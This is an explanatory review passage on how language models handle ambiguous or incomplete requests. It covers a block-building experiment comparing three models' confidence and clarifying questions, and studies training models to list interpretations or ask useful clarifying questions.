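The model builds structures from colored blocks by following instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a color or a number. For example, the speaker asks for three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" beside them. The natural inference is that the yellow stack should also have three blocks. Such inferences are always right for Pia, but for Lisa they are right for only four of the 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model sees the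 structure that the speaker intended.

In one version of the experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. All three drew the natural inference for Pia at least 88% of the time without any examples. Their confidence in incomplete instructions was lower with Lisa, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Their confidence in complete instructions did not change, so the drop was not due to a general distrust of Lisa.

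In the other version, a model could ask one question per structure. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If a question always leads to the right structure, asking earns 5 points overall, while guessing earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the chance that the guess is right, so asking is better only if *p* is below 75%. The best policy is never to ask Pia and, once Lisa's habits are clear, to ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction.

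The table shows what the models did. The last column is an estimate of the final score, worked out from the other three.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Estimated points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |

GPT-5.1 was the best at adjusting its confidence to the speaker, but it asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every gap, whoever was speaking, and scored fewer points than GPT-5.1 despite building more structures correctly. A builder that always drew the natural inference, never asked anything and made no other mistakes would have earned 240 points, more than any of the three models. One that knew both speakers' habits from the start could have earned 340.

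Bila and colleagues contrast this with people, who asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them. These figures exclude the half of participants who never asked anything. Claude's rates were 47.5% and 42.5%, so it did adapt slightly, about half as much as the people who asked questions.

The researchers tested only finished models, so their results cannot show which stage of training is responsible. The results do show that a model can draw the right inference, lose confidence when that inference keeps failing, and still not ask for clarification. Testing pragmatic inference alone would not reveal this problem.

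### Training models to state several interpretations

One remedy is to answer each reasonable interpretation and let the user choose. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this. If a user asks for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" from a film database, the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model states each interpretation and writes a separate database query for it.

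The training data contain all the accepted answers to each question but no explanations of the ambiguity. For an ambiguous question, the reward is the share of accepted answers that the model finds. For a clear question, it is the share of the model's answers that are right, so a correct answer with a needless alternative earns half the reward. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the model found every accepted answer. The last column instead shows what percentage of its answers to clear questions in conversation were right.

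| Method | Conversation | Databases | Databases from another collection | Clear questions in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 40.6 |
| SFT | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 | 70.6 |
| RL | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning found more of the accepted answers than supervised fine-tuning in every case. On the other collection of databases, supervised fine-tuning brought no improvement over the prompt alone. But reinforcement learning did not stop the model from offering extra interpretations of clear questions in conversation, and most of its answers to those questions were still wrong or unnecessary. This is partly because the rewards did not penalize spurious interpretations of ambiguous questions, and the researchers showed the model three ambiguous questions for every clear one.

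Reasoning models had no consistent advantage at this task. With prompting alone, the thinking version of the small Qwen model found every accepted answer to 31.7% of the ambiguous questions in conversation, compared with 45.5% for the instruction-tuned version. Among the 235-billion-parameter versions, the thinking model scored higher than the instruction-tuned model on conversation (50.4% vs. 45.5%) but lower on databases (12.2% vs. 18.3%).

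Listing interpretations works well for questions when answering more than one version takes little extra work. It is less useful when the user wants an action. For example, an assistant that is unsure of the party size should not book both a table for two and a table for six.

### Training models to ask useful questions

A model may need to ask a question before acting on an ambiguous request. *Abstain-R1* (2026) proposes a reward for doing this well. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for declining to answer and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing, so "I need the dog's weight" earns more than "I don't know."

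In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose which clarifying questions to ask. They value a question by how much its answer is likely to improve the result. For example, someone who wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalog cares more about the table than the food, so the assistant should ask about the table first.

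The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model could then question a simulated user. Another language model played the user; it had the full description but was instructed to answer only the Qwen model's questions. The reward was the share of the missing details that appeared in the Qwen model's final description.

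When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterward, so the improvement came from asking rather than better guessing. Some of the improvement may have come from asking for more at once, because the trained model's questions were at least 20 words longer on average and the answers were longer too.

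The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 points less than when the researchers fixed the number. Training with simulated users who might lose patience did not help it deal with such users better.

The researchers also tested the model in 456 sessions with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a reference image. With the trained model, people matched the image more closely, answered fewer questions and spent less time than with the original model. In these sessions, both models kept asking questions until the person chose to stop or had answered 15. The study is good evidence that training can teach a model which questions to ask, but it did not test whether the model can identify requests that are clear enough to need no questions.
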